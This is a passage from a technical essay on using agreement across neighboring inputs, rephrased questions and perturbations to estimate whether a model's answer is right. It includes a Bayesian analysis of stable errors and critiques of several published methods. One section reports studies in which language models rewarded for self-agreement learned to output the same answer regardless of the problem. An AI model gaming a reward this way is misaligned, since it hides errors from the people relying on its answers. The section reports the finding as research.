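a − b = (2μ − 1) · (1 − v/(μ(1 − μ))).

The second factor is never negative, and it is zero only if the model answers each question either correctly under all wordings or wrongly under all of them. Otherwise, right answers are more stable than wrong ones if the model's accuracy is above one half, and less stable if it is below.

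Suppose the model is right on 90% of the wordings for half the questions and on 30% for the other half. Its accuracy is 0.6, and the formulas give a = 0.75 and b = 0.625. The gap is small because the model gives the same wrong answer under most wordings of the harder questions. Koriat's participants behaved similarly on deceptive questions, where most of the considerations that came to mind supported a wrong answer.

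Wrong answers can vary more when more answers are possible. If the wrong replies to each question split evenly among five different answers, a stays at 0.75 and b falls to 0.125. Agreement is therefore more informative for open-ended questions than for yes-or-no questions, provided that the model doesn't repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

For a constant classifier, a and b are both 1, so agreement leaves the odds unchanged however many neighbors there are. Tao and colleagues define a model as perfectly calibrated when its confidence in each label equals the share of neighbors that receive that label. One weakness of this definition is that a constant classifier that reports 100% confidence satisfies it, even though its ordinary calibration error on ten equally common classes is 0.9.

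### Models trained to agree with themselves

Training can produce something close to a constant classifier. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems without showing it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and was rewarded for resampling agreement, meaning that a solution received a reward if its final answer matched the most common one.

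At first this worked well. On two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems roughly matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues explain that giving the same response to every input earns the maximum reward. Such a model would also have near-perfect neighborhood consistency, since its answer hardly depends on the question.

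Later studies found the same weakness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded several models for matching the majority answer. Only the models with specialized mathematical training improved. A general-purpose model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged toward a single output. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that agreement among a model's samples rose much faster when the model trained on its own majority answers than when it trained on correct ones, without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

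Encouraging the model to try more varied answers doesn't solve the problem by itself. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyzes training on a single problem and proves that exploration preserves the order of the answers' probabilities if it treats all answers alike. Such exploration can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it can't make that answer more likely than a wrong one that started out more likely.

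Agreement may still be a useful test despite these results. The early gains in the experiments suggest that it tracked correctness before the reward favored it directly. Training on correct answers also doesn't reward a model for giving the same answer to every question, because that answer would usually be wrong. But there is reason to distrust agreement as evidence if the model was rewarded for it, and users of a black-box model may not know whether it was.

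### The ceiling that stable errors impose

Most models are somewhere between the first Bayesian example, where every wrong answer is fragile, and the constant classifier, where none is. Suppose a share s of wrong answers is exactly as stable as right answers, while the others still survive each neighbor with probability b. Then

P(right | all k agree) = p·aᵏ / (p·aᵏ + (1 − p)·[s·aᵏ + (1 − s)·bᵏ]).

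As k grows, bᵏ becomes negligible next to aᵏ, and the probability approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)·s).

If 30% of wrong answers are this stable and the earlier invented numbers stay the same, five agreements give a 0.82 probability that the answer is correct, instead of 0.97. Adding more neighbors can raise this only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 0.83. Stable errors pass each test as often as right answers do, so once the fragile errors are gone, further tests don't change the proportion of right answers among those that remain.

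Some errors may be even more stable than right answers. If a model ignores the question and gives a default answer, no rewording will change it, whereas a right answer may fail when the wording becomes awkward. The last column of the table assumes that 30% of wrong answers never change:

| Neighbors, all agreeing | No stable errors | 30% of errors as stable as right answers | 30% of errors never change |
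|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

In the last column, each further agreement after the fourth neighbor makes the answer less credible. After twenty agreements, the answer is more likely to be wrong than right, because only 12% of right answers stay the same across that many neighbors, while all the unchanging errors do.

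Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyze the same effect in police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. From experiments on eyewitnesses, they estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then assume that in a few biased line-ups, 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, and one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three.

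In the line-up example, a 1% failure rate matters because witnesses rarely all agree in a fair line-up but often do in a biased one. The share of stable errors similarly affects how strongly agreement among neighbors supports an answer. That share must be measured on real models, because it can't be derived from Bayes' theorem or by sampling more neighbors.

### When neighbors repeat each other

The calculations so far assume that the neighbors are independent for any given kind of answer. Five rewordings that differ only in punctuation would be far from independent. If the model responds to all five in the same way, the first agreement guarantees the other four, so they add no information. With the original numbers, the probability of a right answer is then 0.73, the same as after one agreement. If there is an even chance that the model responds to all five in the same way, and the neighbors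 are otherwise independent, the probability after five agreements is 0.81.

Neighbors can depend on each other in less obvious ways. A misleading name in a question may remain in every rewording and cause the same error each time. Varying the sentence structure more widely won't help unless some rewordings also weaken that cue. But changing the question too much to get independent evidence may change its correct answer, which would break the assumption that nearby inputs share one.

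The recipe can also favor the model's original answer. Khan and Fu give their rephrasing program the model's answer, and the program writes a new question that should have the same answer. If that answer was wrong for the original question, it may still be right for the new one. The model can then repeat it correctly, and the test will count this as support for the original mistake. In the Bayesian formula, such neighbors raise b.

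An unrepresentative sample of neighbors can still be useful if it separates right answers from wrong ones. One can test this by running the recipe on questions with known answers and comparing how often full agreement occurs when the answer is right and when it is wrong. Because this test measures full agreement directly, it accounts for any dependence between the neighbors. The ratio of the two rates can replace (a/b)ᵏ in the calculation, but it applies only to the same model and recipe, and to questions on which errors are about as stable as in the test.

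## How are nearby inputs sampled when the model can be inspected?

Someone who has a model's weights can see which parts of an input affected the answer and make neighbors by changing those parts. They can also leave the input unchanged and alter the numbers the network computes from it, or compare those numbers with the ones it computes for its training examples.

### Why random changes are a weak test

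A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has 150,528 values. Even if each value could only stay the same or drop to zero, the photograph would have 2^150,528 possible neighbors. Jha and colleagues argue that sampling such a neighborhood accurately becomes exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows.

100 random neighbors are enough to estimate the agreement rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, in any number of dimensions. But most small changes to the input don't affect the answer, so the rate is close to 100% for right and wrong answers alike. In the Bayesian formula, a and b are then both near 1, so agreement hardly changes the odds.

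Jha and colleagues measured how much each input value contributed to a network's decisions on ImageNet and found that a few values contributed far more than the rest. Suppose that only 0.2% of the values can flip a photograph's label, and that we change one randomly chosen value at a time. After 100 tries, there is only an 18% chance that we have changed any of the values that can flip the label.

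### Attribution-based confidence

A method published in 2019 samples nearby inputs by changing the influential input values more often. It identifies these values by attribution, which divides a network's score among the features of the input. Here a feature is a single input value, such as the brightness of a pixel.

One way to compute attributions, called integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x⁰, often an entirely black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. At each point on the way, it measures the slope of the score F with respect to feature j, meaning how fast the score changes as that feature changes. The attribution is the average slope times the total change in the feature:

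Aⱼ = (xⱼ − x⁰ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xⱼ)(x⁰ + t(x − x⁰)) dt.

The attributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(x⁰), a property called completeness. The confidence metric then takes four steps:

1. Run the network on x, record the label and compute the attributions for that label's score.
2. Give each feature the probability |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|.
3. Make altered copies of x by setting features to their baseline values with these probabilities.
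4. Report the share of copies that keep the original label.

The result is an agreement rate over neighbors chosen because they are likely to change the answer. Computing it requires no training data or labeled examples.

An invented example shows how much the choice of neighbors matters. A linear classifier has the score 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3.5 and labels an input "cat" when the score is positive. For the input (1, 2, 1), the score is 2.5. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 3, 2 and 1, so the ratios Aⱼ/xⱼ are 3, 1 and 1. The recipe therefore picks the first feature 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. Only setting the first feature to zero flips the label, so the metric approaches 40% as the number of copies grows. Picking the three features equally often would give 67%.

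Neither figure is the probability that "cat" is correct, since the calculation doesn't take into account how often the classifier is right. In a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) nevertheless describe attribution-based confidence as representing that probability. Using it that way would require comparing its values with accuracy on labeled examples.

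The published algorithm is also unclear about how many features to change in each copy. Taken literally, it changes one on average, because the probabilities sum to 1, and changing one value in 150,528 would rarely change the predicted label. In their motivating example, Jha and colleagues instead hide the features with the top 0.2% or 4% of attributions. A photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, keeps its label when they do this. When they add a printed patch designed to make the network predict "banana" and then hide the patched photograph's top features, many of the copies are labeled "yawl" again.

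### The approximation behind the ratio

Why divide the attribution by the value of the feature? Jha and colleagues claim that Aⱼ/xⱼ approximates the slope of the score at x, so that features with a high ratio are the ones to which the label is most sensitive. With a baseline of zero, the definition gives

Aⱼ/xⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xⱼ)(tx) dt,

which is the average slope on the way from black to x. The claim is therefore that the average slope is close to the slope at the end.

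Their argument starts from completeness, the property that the attributions always add up to the score. A small change in the score therefore equals the change in their sum. They take the effect of feature j to be the change in its own attribution, Aⱼ. By the product rule, this is the average slope plus xⱼ times the rate at which the average slope changes. They drop the second term, assuming that the linear part of the attribution dominates. The argument also leaves out the effect of feature j on other features' attributions, although each attribution depends on the whole input.

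For a linear score, the ratios equal the weights exactly, as in the cat example. For a curved score, the ratio can be far from the slope. Suppose a score rises one for one with a feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat, and the feature's value is 2. The slope there is zero, but the attribution is 1, so the ratio is 0.5. A reviewer of the paper by Jha and colleagues raised this objection in general terms in a review the conference published. Integrated gradients are valued because they give importance to features whose slope has fallen to zero, the reviewer argued, and this is hard to reconcile with a theorem that equates the ratio with the slope.

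The same reviewer thought the method didn't need the theorem, since it is plausible that changing unimportant features seldom changes the answer. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the division by xⱼ. The algorithm sets a feature to its baseline instead of changing it slightly, which lowers a linear score by exactly Aⱼ. A nearly black pixel can have a steep slope and a high ratio even though turning it fully black changes almost nothing.

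Pixels that are already black are also a problem, because their ratio is 0/0 and setting them to black doesn't change the image. The reviewer warned that a black baseline makes it impossible to highlight such pixels. For white digits on a black background, the test can erase parts of a stroke but can't add one, so it would miss that adding a few strokes turns a 3 into an 8.

### Tests on unfamiliar and adversarial images

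Jha and colleagues tested the metric on a network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They also gave the network images of clothing (FashionMNIST) and of the letters A to J (notMNIST), for which every answer it can give is wrong. The metric exceeded 0.85 for 70% of the digits, 19% of the clothing and 26% of the letters.

The scores for digits and letters differ, but a threshold of 0.85 would reject 30% of the ordinary digits and still accept about a quarter of the letters. If we knew only whether each score was above 0.85, the AUROC for telling digits from letters would be 0.72, though the full scores could give a higher one. Telling digits from letters is also easier than telling right answers from wrong ones among ordinary digits, which these figures don't measure.

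The metric fell along with the network's accuracy when digits were rotated by up to 50 degrees. It was lower for images altered by standard attack methods, which search for small changes that make a network err. It was also low for most of the 1,000 ImageNet photographs with adversarial patches. These results appear as plots of the distribution of scores, which makes them hard to compare with results from other methods.

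The reviewers of Jha and colleagues' paper asked for such a comparison. One suggested reporting the AUROC for identifying misclassified examples, or the improvement in accuracy when the network abstains on its least confident answers. This reviewer saw no clear advantage of the method over Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the network's scores using labeled examples. Jha and colleagues had argued that their method is useful when no labeled examples are available for this, but the reviewer replied that people who build networks usually have some.

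Another reviewer doubted that attributions for ImageNet photographs are concentrated on a few pixels, and pointed out that an attacker who knows about the metric could design an image that fools the network and still gets a high confidence score. Jha and colleagues accept that such attacks are possible, but argue that fooling both the network and the metric is harder than fooling the network alone.

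Agreement over Kalita and Singh's six fixed alterations predicted correctness less well than softmax confidence did. Choosing the alterations by attribution might narrow that gap, but the 2019 results on digits, letters and patches give little reason to assume the gap would close.

### Pixels and internal features

The 2019 algorithm for attribution-based confidence blackens pixels and doesn't use the network's learned internal representation to pick neighbors. Khan and Fu cite it as a method that perturbs inputs "in feature space", which is correct if features are input values, as Jha and colleagues use the word. But Khan and Fu build on it with an argument about the learned representation. They reason that a good representation places different surface forms of the same input close together, so a different surface form is a neighbor of the original.

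The difference matters because two images can be close in one space and far apart in the other. Moving a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by the width of a stripe changes a large share of its pixels, but a good network will represent the two photographs similarly. In an adversarial image, the change is too small for people to notice, but successive layers of the network magnify it until the representation resembles that of another class, as *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes.

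Distances between internal features have no fixed unit, unlike distances between pixel values. If we multiply all the numbers in the last internal layer by 10 and divide the weights applied to them by 10, the network's output for each input stays the same, but all distances in that layer become ten times as large. A radius ε chosen for one network therefore can't simply be reused for another.

The more serious problem is that the model's own mistakes shape its internal distances. If a network has learned to ignore the difference between two kinds of mushroom, it will place photographs of them close together even though they need different labels. Closeness in this space is evidence that the model treats two inputs alike, but it is evidence that they have the same correct answer only if the model has learned the right distinctions. Adding random noise in this space can also produce a list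 of numbers that no real image would produce, in which case there is no correct answer to compare with.

### Consistency Calibration

Tao and colleagues use agreement as a replacement for the network's stated confidence. If 800 of 1,000 perturbed copies of an input get the label "cat", their method reports a confidence of 80% in "cat". They consider three places to add the perturbation:

- They can alter the image, but then every copy requires a full run of the network.
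- They can add noise to the last internal representation, so that only the final layer has to run again.
- They can add noise directly to the list of scores, which only requires finding the highest score again.

They recommend adding noise to the scores because it takes by far the least compute and works well. The table shows some of their calibration errors, in percentage points. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, unlike ResNet-50.

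| Images and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Consistency Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.34 | 1.38 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 5.71 | 1.25 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 6.40 | 3.76 | 1.72 |

These are large improvements, but noise in the scores tells us nothing about nearby images. The network runs once, and everything after that depends only on the scores from that run. With two labels, a gap of γ between the scores, and independent Gaussian noise of spread σ in each score,

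agreement = Φ(γ/(√2·σ)).

This and softmax confidence both rise with γ, so they have the same AUROC, as in the linear case. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale T, the probability that a label gets the highest noisy score is exactly its softmax probability after dividing all scores by T. Temperature scaling is therefore a version of Consistency Calibration with Gumbel noise and unlimited samples. The versions that Tao and colleagues test differ from it in the shape of the noise.

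Their own explanation of why the method works fits this. Among CIFAR-10 predictions with a confidence above 99%, the gap between the top two scores was much larger for right answers than for wrong ones. Softmax confidence hides this difference because it is already near its maximum. The next table works out two invented cases with two labels:

| Gap γ | Softmax | Temperature scaling, T = 4 | Agreement, Gaussian noise, σ = 4 |
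|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 78% | 81% |
| 15 | 99.99997% | 98% | 99.6% |

The noise spreads the values out so that they are easier to believe as probabilities, but the second prediction already ranked above the first.

Choosing the strength and type of the noise also requires labeled examples. Tao and colleagues pick the setting with the lowest calibration error on a separate labeled set. As an alternative that needs no labels, they suggest perturbing the image with the same random crops and flips used to train the model. That version does examine neighboring images, but it requires many more runs.

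Calibration error was lower, but the negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to the correct label, was worse than with the other methods. The gains don't require counting labels. Averaging the softmax probabilities over the noisy scores gave a calibration error of 0.72 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.78 for counting, though counting did better on CIFAR-100 (1.25 against 1.52).

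### Deep k-nearest neighbors

The methods so far use the model's predictions for neighbors. Papernot and McDaniel instead use the labels of real training examples. For each layer of a network, they find the 75 training examples whose internal representations are most similar to that of the new input x. Across all layers, they count how many of these examples have a label other than the candidate label j. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).

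To judge whether a count is high, the method computes the same count for a few hundred labeled examples held out of training, using each example's correct label. The support for label j is the share of these examples whose count is at least as high as α(x, j). The method predicts the label with the most support, and the prediction's credibility is that label's support.

Suppose a network's four layers give 300 neighbors, and 30 of them aren't labeled 7. If 75 of 750 held-out digits had 30 or more mismatched neighbors, the credibility of the answer 7 is 10%. This means that only a tenth of ordinary digits get as little support from the training data, not that the answer has a 10% chance of being correct.

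On a network for MNIST digits, average credibility was 6% for the letters of notMNIST and 9% for digits rotated by 45 degrees, while average softmax confidence was 33% and 31%. The two scores have different meanings, so the lower averages alone don't prove that credibility separates familiar from unfamiliar images better. Papernot and McDaniel got a more telling result when they searched for test images on which the method disagreed with the official label but had high credibility. They found several whose official labels were wrong or doubtful.

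The method also corrected some adversarial images. One attack reduced the digit network's accuracy to 0.7%, and using the neighbors' labels raised it to 94.4%. Another attack also reduced accuracy to 0.7%, but using the neighbors' labels raised it only to 16.8%. Papernot and McDaniel suspect that the second attack gives its images some real characteristics of the wrong class.

Because people supplied the labels of the training examples, this check can expose some stable errors. If a network classifies a whole region of images as "dog", its predictions for perturbed copies of an image in that region will all agree. But if the training examples whose representations are closest at the earlier layers are mostly labeled "cat", the credibility will be low. The check fails if the network mixes up the two classes at every layer, or if the training labels contain the same mistake. It also doesn't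 account for how far away the 75 nearest examples are, so a very unusual input can look credible if those examples happen to have the same label. And it needs the training data, which companies rarely publish with a model.

### Another measure with the same name

Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023) also use the term "neighborhood consistency" in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, but to mean whether an input has the same neighbors in several embedding models. An embedding model turns an input into a list of numbers that other programs can use for many tasks, and gives no answer itself.

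They take a fixed set of 5,000 reference images and M models trained separately in the same way. For each model i, they find the set Nᵢ of the 100 reference images closest to the input. The measure compares these sets for every pair of models:

NC = (1/M²) · Σ over pairs i < j of |Nᵢ ∩ Nⱼ| / |Nᵢ ∪ Nⱼ|.

Each fraction is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With ten models, complete agreement gives 0.45, because the 45 pairs each contribute 1 and the sum is divided by M², which is 100.

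Comparing the lists of numbers directly would not work. Two models can represent the same images in rotated versions of the same space, so that the numbers differ completely while every task built on them gives the same results. A shared neighbor avoids this problem. Park and colleagues prove that if one reference image stays within distance ε of the input in every model, then the variance of the predictions built on the different models is at most

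(√2·L·ε + σ)².

Here L limits how fast these predictions can change with distance, and σ² is their variance for the reference image. The theorem limits how much the predictions disagree, but they could still all be wrong, just as a model can repeat the same wrong answer across neighboring inputs.

In experiments, the measure predicted how well simple classifiers built on the embeddings would perform on each image. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two scores as the share of image pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On tasks with the same kind of images as in training, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 when the classifiers were judged by the accuracy of their probabilities. Without ties, this means the measure ordered 59% to 68% of pairs correctly. The distance to the nearest reference image did slightly better in one setting, but its correlation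 fell as low as −0.16 in others.

In a later version of the work, Park and colleagues no longer train several models, but make ten slightly different ones by adding random noise to the weights of one model. If the noise is too weak, all the models find the same neighbors, and if it is too strong, the neighbors are random. They choose the strength at which the scores of the training images vary most, which requires no labels. The correlations were a little lower, from 0.12 to 0.32 on the same tasks, but remained positive in every setting they tested. The original measure needs only the embeddings that each model returns, while the new one requires access to the model's weights.

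## How can rephrased questions stand in for nearby inputs?

People who use a model through a company's website or programming interface usually see only its answers, so they cannot run tests that need gradients, weights or internal features. Khan and Fu (2023), in *Selective Prediction for Open-Ended Question Answering in Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, proposed testing such a model with reworded questions. Their longer 2024 paper, *Consistency and Uncertainty*, appears to be the first full attempt to adapt the definition of neighborhood consistency to black-box models. It covers visual question answering, in which a model gives a short answer to a question about an image.

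### Neighbors in a space nobody can see

The definition requires points close to x in feature space, but a user of a black-box model has only the photograph and the question, and can't see the features the model computes from them. The user also isn't given equivalent questions, so someone has to write them.

Khan and Fu add practical restrictions. Each query costs money, the company may limit the number of queries, and it may forbid customers from training other models on the answers. These restrictions rule out an earlier method by Spencer Whitehead and colleagues, who trained a second model to predict the first one's errors. That method needs the first model's internal representation and a set of questions with known answers.

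When a model's features are hidden, a user can't sample points near a question directly but can rephrase the question. If a good representation places different wordings of a question close together, asking a rephrased version is much like sampling a point from the original's ε-neighborhood.

For a hidden model, this closeness is an assumption. The argument applies to models with a good representation, but the test is partly meant to find out whether the model represents the question well. Outsiders can't measure the distance, so ε is unknown, and the rephrasings of one question may be much farther apart than those of another. Khan and Fu used public models in their experiments, so they could have measured the distances, but they illustrate the idea with a diagram instead.

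Some evidence casts doubt on the assumption. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces a medical model's inconsistent answers to its processing of text, and identifies an internal feature that responds to the phrasing of a question. *MM-R³* (2024) reports that BLIP-2, which Khan and Fu also used, was perfectly consistent when asked the same question repeatedly without randomness, but much less consistent when the question was rephrased. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four recent systems for reading pathology slides changed between 8% and 23% of their answers when questions were rephrased, with no detectable change in accuracy.

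The test is still useful when a model represents two wordings of one question very differently. If the model also answers them differently, we learn that its answer depends on the wording, but not how close x is to a decision boundary.

### From an answer to new questions and back

To produce the rewordings, Khan and Fu turn question answering around. They train a small model, the question generator, to take an image and an answer and write a question. The test has four steps:

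1. Ask the black-box model the original question about the image and record its answer a₀.
2. Give the image and a₀ to the generator, which writes a question that should have that answer.
3. Ask the black-box model the new question about the same image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k replies, and report the share n/k that match a₀.

The generator picks its words partly at random, so it can write a different question each time. Khan and Fu use up to five questions, so the test takes up to six queries for each answer.

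In one example from Khan and Fu's supplement, the original question is "What is this object, please?" and the answer is "scissors". Given the photograph and that answer, the generator produced "what is this object?", which is nearly the original question, along with a question about the object on the table, two about the tool, and "what are the scissors being used for?"

The supplement doesn't list the replies, but suppose the model answers "scissors" to four questions and "cutting" to the one about what scissors are used for. Then n = 4 and the agreement rate is 80%. All five answers are correct, but the rate is below 100% because the last question has a different answer.

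The generator receives only the image and the model's answer, a₀, so the original question can affect the agreement rate only through that answer. Suppose a photograph shows two cats and one dog, and the model answers "2" when asked how many cats there are and, wrongly, "2" when asked how many dogs there are. In both cases the generator receives the same photograph and the same "2", so it writes the same kinds of questions, probably about the cats. The model correctly answers "2" again, and the wrong answer gets the same expected score as the right one.

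The test can therefore catch an answer that doesn't fit the picture, though it can't directly catch one that fits the picture but doesn't fit the question. How much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors are of the second kind.

A perfect generator would make the problem worse, because it would always produce a question to which a₀ is the correct answer. The test would then measure how well the model answers other questions about the image rather than check its original answer. That may still be informative, because a model that misreads an image once may misread it again.

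Before this test, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, trained models with the loop from answer to question and back. Their question generator received more information than the one in this test, namely the model's probabilities for all the answers and the parts of the image the model had attended to while answering the original question. They trained the generator to reconstruct that question. This requires access to the model's internals, which a user of a black-box model doesn't have.

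### When the new questions aren't rephrasings

"What are the scissors being used for?" presupposes the answer it is supposed to test. Another example in the supplement starts from the question "What type of food are the people eating?" and the answer "big sandwich". The generated questions included "why is she holding the sandwich in her hands?" and "why are the people hungry?", neither of which has "big sandwich" as its answer. Even a perfect model would answer both differently from the original question, so questions like these lower a, the probability that a neighbor preserves a right answer. Naming the sandwich in the question could also increase agreement, if it makes a model more likely to repeat the word whether or not it is right.

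Four of the nine example sets of five rewordings also contain the same question twice. The second copy adds no information if the model is deterministic. For "What are the boys pushing up the ramp?", with the answer "bicycle", all five rewordings asked what the boy or child was riding.

Khan and Fu also gave the generator answers that made no sense for the image. For a picture of surfers and the answer "unicorns", it wrote "what animals are in the water?" and "what animals are painted on the surfboard?", as if there were unicorns in the scene. They call this a hallucination and say a question like "what animals are not present?" would have been more correct. They suspect the generator can't write such questions because its training data contain very few of them.

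The hallucinated questions suit the test better than the one they recommend. Suppose the black-box model had mistakenly answered "unicorns". If it were then asked what animals are in the water, it would have to repeat the mistake for the error to pass the test. If it were asked what animals are not present, it could truthfully answer "unicorns", and the test would count that as evidence for the original, wrong answer.

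Khan and Fu concede that many of the generated questions aren't rephrasings and suggest calling them pseudo-rephrasings, by analogy with pseudo-labels, the machine-made labels that some training methods use in place of human ones. To explain why they work, they divide the black-box model into an encoder E, which turns the image v and the question q into a list of numbers, and a decoder D, which turns that list into an answer:

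f(v, q) = D(E(v, q)).

The model repeats its answer if the encoder places the new questions in a part of the space that the decoder maps to the same answer. They argue that whether a new question should have the same answer as the original matters more than whether it is a valid rephrasing.

This weaker condition describes when a model will answer consistently, but doesn't explain why it should do so more often when it is right. It also no longer requires the questions to be close together in the model's representation. "How many roses are in the vase?" and "How many chairs are at the table?" may both have the answer 5, but nobody would expect a good representation to place them close together for that reason. The questions about the sandwich fail even this condition, since they should have different answers. Only experiments can support the remaining claim that the questions are good enough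 in practice.

Shah and colleagues found that invalid questions can do harm, at least in training. When they rewarded one model for giving consistent answers to all the generated questions, its accuracy on the benchmark VQAv2 fell from 65.4% to 60.8%. When they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly or that were very similar to the original, its accuracy was 65.5%. Khan and Fu's algorithm doesn't filter its questions. They couldn't check whether the model answered correctly, since the right answer is unknown, but they could have used a separate language model to compare each new question with the original.

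People can also write the rephrasings. Shah and colleagues paid annotators to reword 40,504 questions from VQAv2 three times each, and had a second group reject rewordings that were ungrammatical or had a different answer. The second group flagged only 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings. Even with these cleaner rewordings, models of the time gave unstable answers. MUTAN, for example, was right on 56.7% of wordings on average, but on all four wordings for only 32.8% of the questions. People rewrite too slowly to check answers as they arrive, so Khan and Fu use a generator.

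### Models, datasets and results

Khan and Fu tested ALBEF and BLIP, which each have about 200 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and a version of BLIP-2 whose language model has 11 billion. They built the question generator from an early version of BLIP and trained it on questions from VQAv2. When BLIP is also the black-box model, it and the generator share much of their training and may have some of the same weaknesses.

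The table describes the datasets, with results for BLIP:

| Dataset | Questions | Type of question | BLIP's accuracy | Share with five agreeing questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 40,000 | similar to the training questions | 83.7% | highest of the three |
| OK-VQA | 5,000 | requires knowledge from outside the image | 47.7% | about 40% |
| AdVQA | 10,000 | written by people trying to make models fail | 43.0% | about a sixth |

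BLIP's own confidence worked well on VQAv2, where dropping the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence left almost no errors. On the other two datasets, the error rate was still 35% to 40% after dropping half the answers. The model was badly overconfident on AdVQA. At the middle of its range of confidence, its confidence after temperature scaling was 96%, but its accuracy was 60%.

On all three datasets, answers were right more often when more of the generated questions confirmed them, though this relationship was weakest on AdVQA. Agreement and confidence ranked the answers differently, since many answers confirmed by five questions had low confidence.

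Khan and Fu then looked at selective prediction. They took only the answers that at least n generated questions had confirmed, ranked them by confidence, and recorded how many the model could give before its risk exceeded a limit. These are some of the coverage figures:

| Dataset and permitted risk | BLIP, all questions | BLIP, five agree | ALBEF, all questions | ALBEF, five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
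| OK-VQA, 20% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| AdVQA, 40% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| AdVQA, 30% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

On OK-VQA, the improvement looks large for both models. On AdVQA, BLIP's coverage hardly changes at a risk of 40% and falls by more than half at 30%. Many of the answers that BLIP gave with high confidence and then repeated five times were evidently wrong. The fall may not mean much by itself, because it involves few questions (4% of a sixth of 10,000 is fewer than 70) and ALBEF's coverage rose at the same risk. But it fits a general weakness of the method. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* that a model that misreads a chart the same way in every style will always agree with itself.

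### What the coverage figures count

Requiring agreement lets BLIP answer fewer questions at the same risk, even though coverage on OK-VQA rises from 0.25 to 0.44.

The two figures are shares of different totals. The 0.25 is a share of all the questions in OK-VQA, but the 0.44 is a share of the questions on which all five generated questions agreed, which make up only about 40% of the dataset. The same table confirms this, because coverage in the five-agreement row reaches 0.95 at a risk of 40%. That would be impossible if it were a share of all the questions. As a share of the whole dataset, coverage at 20% risk is

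0.44 × 0.40 ≈ 0.18.

Out of 5,000 questions, BLIP can answer about 1,250 at this risk if it uses confidence alone, and about 880 if it also requires five agreements. The result is similar at other levels of risk:

| Permitted risk | Confidence alone | Five agree, share of those questions | Five agree, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 19% | 8% |
| 15% | 18% | 31% | 12% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% | 18% |
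| 30% | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| 40% | 61% | 95% | 38% |

The questions with five agreements would have to make up 57% of the dataset (0.25/0.44) to match confidence alone at 20% risk. The loss is far greater on AdVQA, where the 0.53 at 40% risk applies to about a sixth of the questions, so it amounts to 9% of the dataset, compared with 51% for confidence alone.

The rise from 0.25 to 0.44 could occur even if agreement made no difference to accuracy among answers with the same confidence. Confident answers are more likely to have five agreeing questions, so a group selected for agreement contains a larger share of confident answers, and more of the group passes any given confidence threshold.

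Khan and Fu's figures also suggest that agreement alone is a weaker guide than confidence. BLIP can answer nearly all the OK-VQA questions with five agreements at a permitted risk of 40%, and all of them at 45%, so the group's error rate is between 40% and 45%, compared with 52% for the whole dataset. On the 40% of questions where BLIP is most confident, its error rate is 30%. On AdVQA, the group with five agreements has an error rate between 50% and 55%, only slightly below the overall 57%, while the most confident fifth of the answers has an error rate of about 35%.

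Bayes' theorem allows a comparison with the earlier invented example, in which five agreements multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 18.9. For BLIP on OK-VQA, the odds rise from 0.91 to between 1.2 and 1.5, a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6. If every answer is counted as simply right or wrong, about half of the right answers and about a third of the wrong ones got five agreements. Requiring all five therefore discards about half of the right answers to remove about two thirds of the errors, many of which a confidence threshold would have removed anyway.

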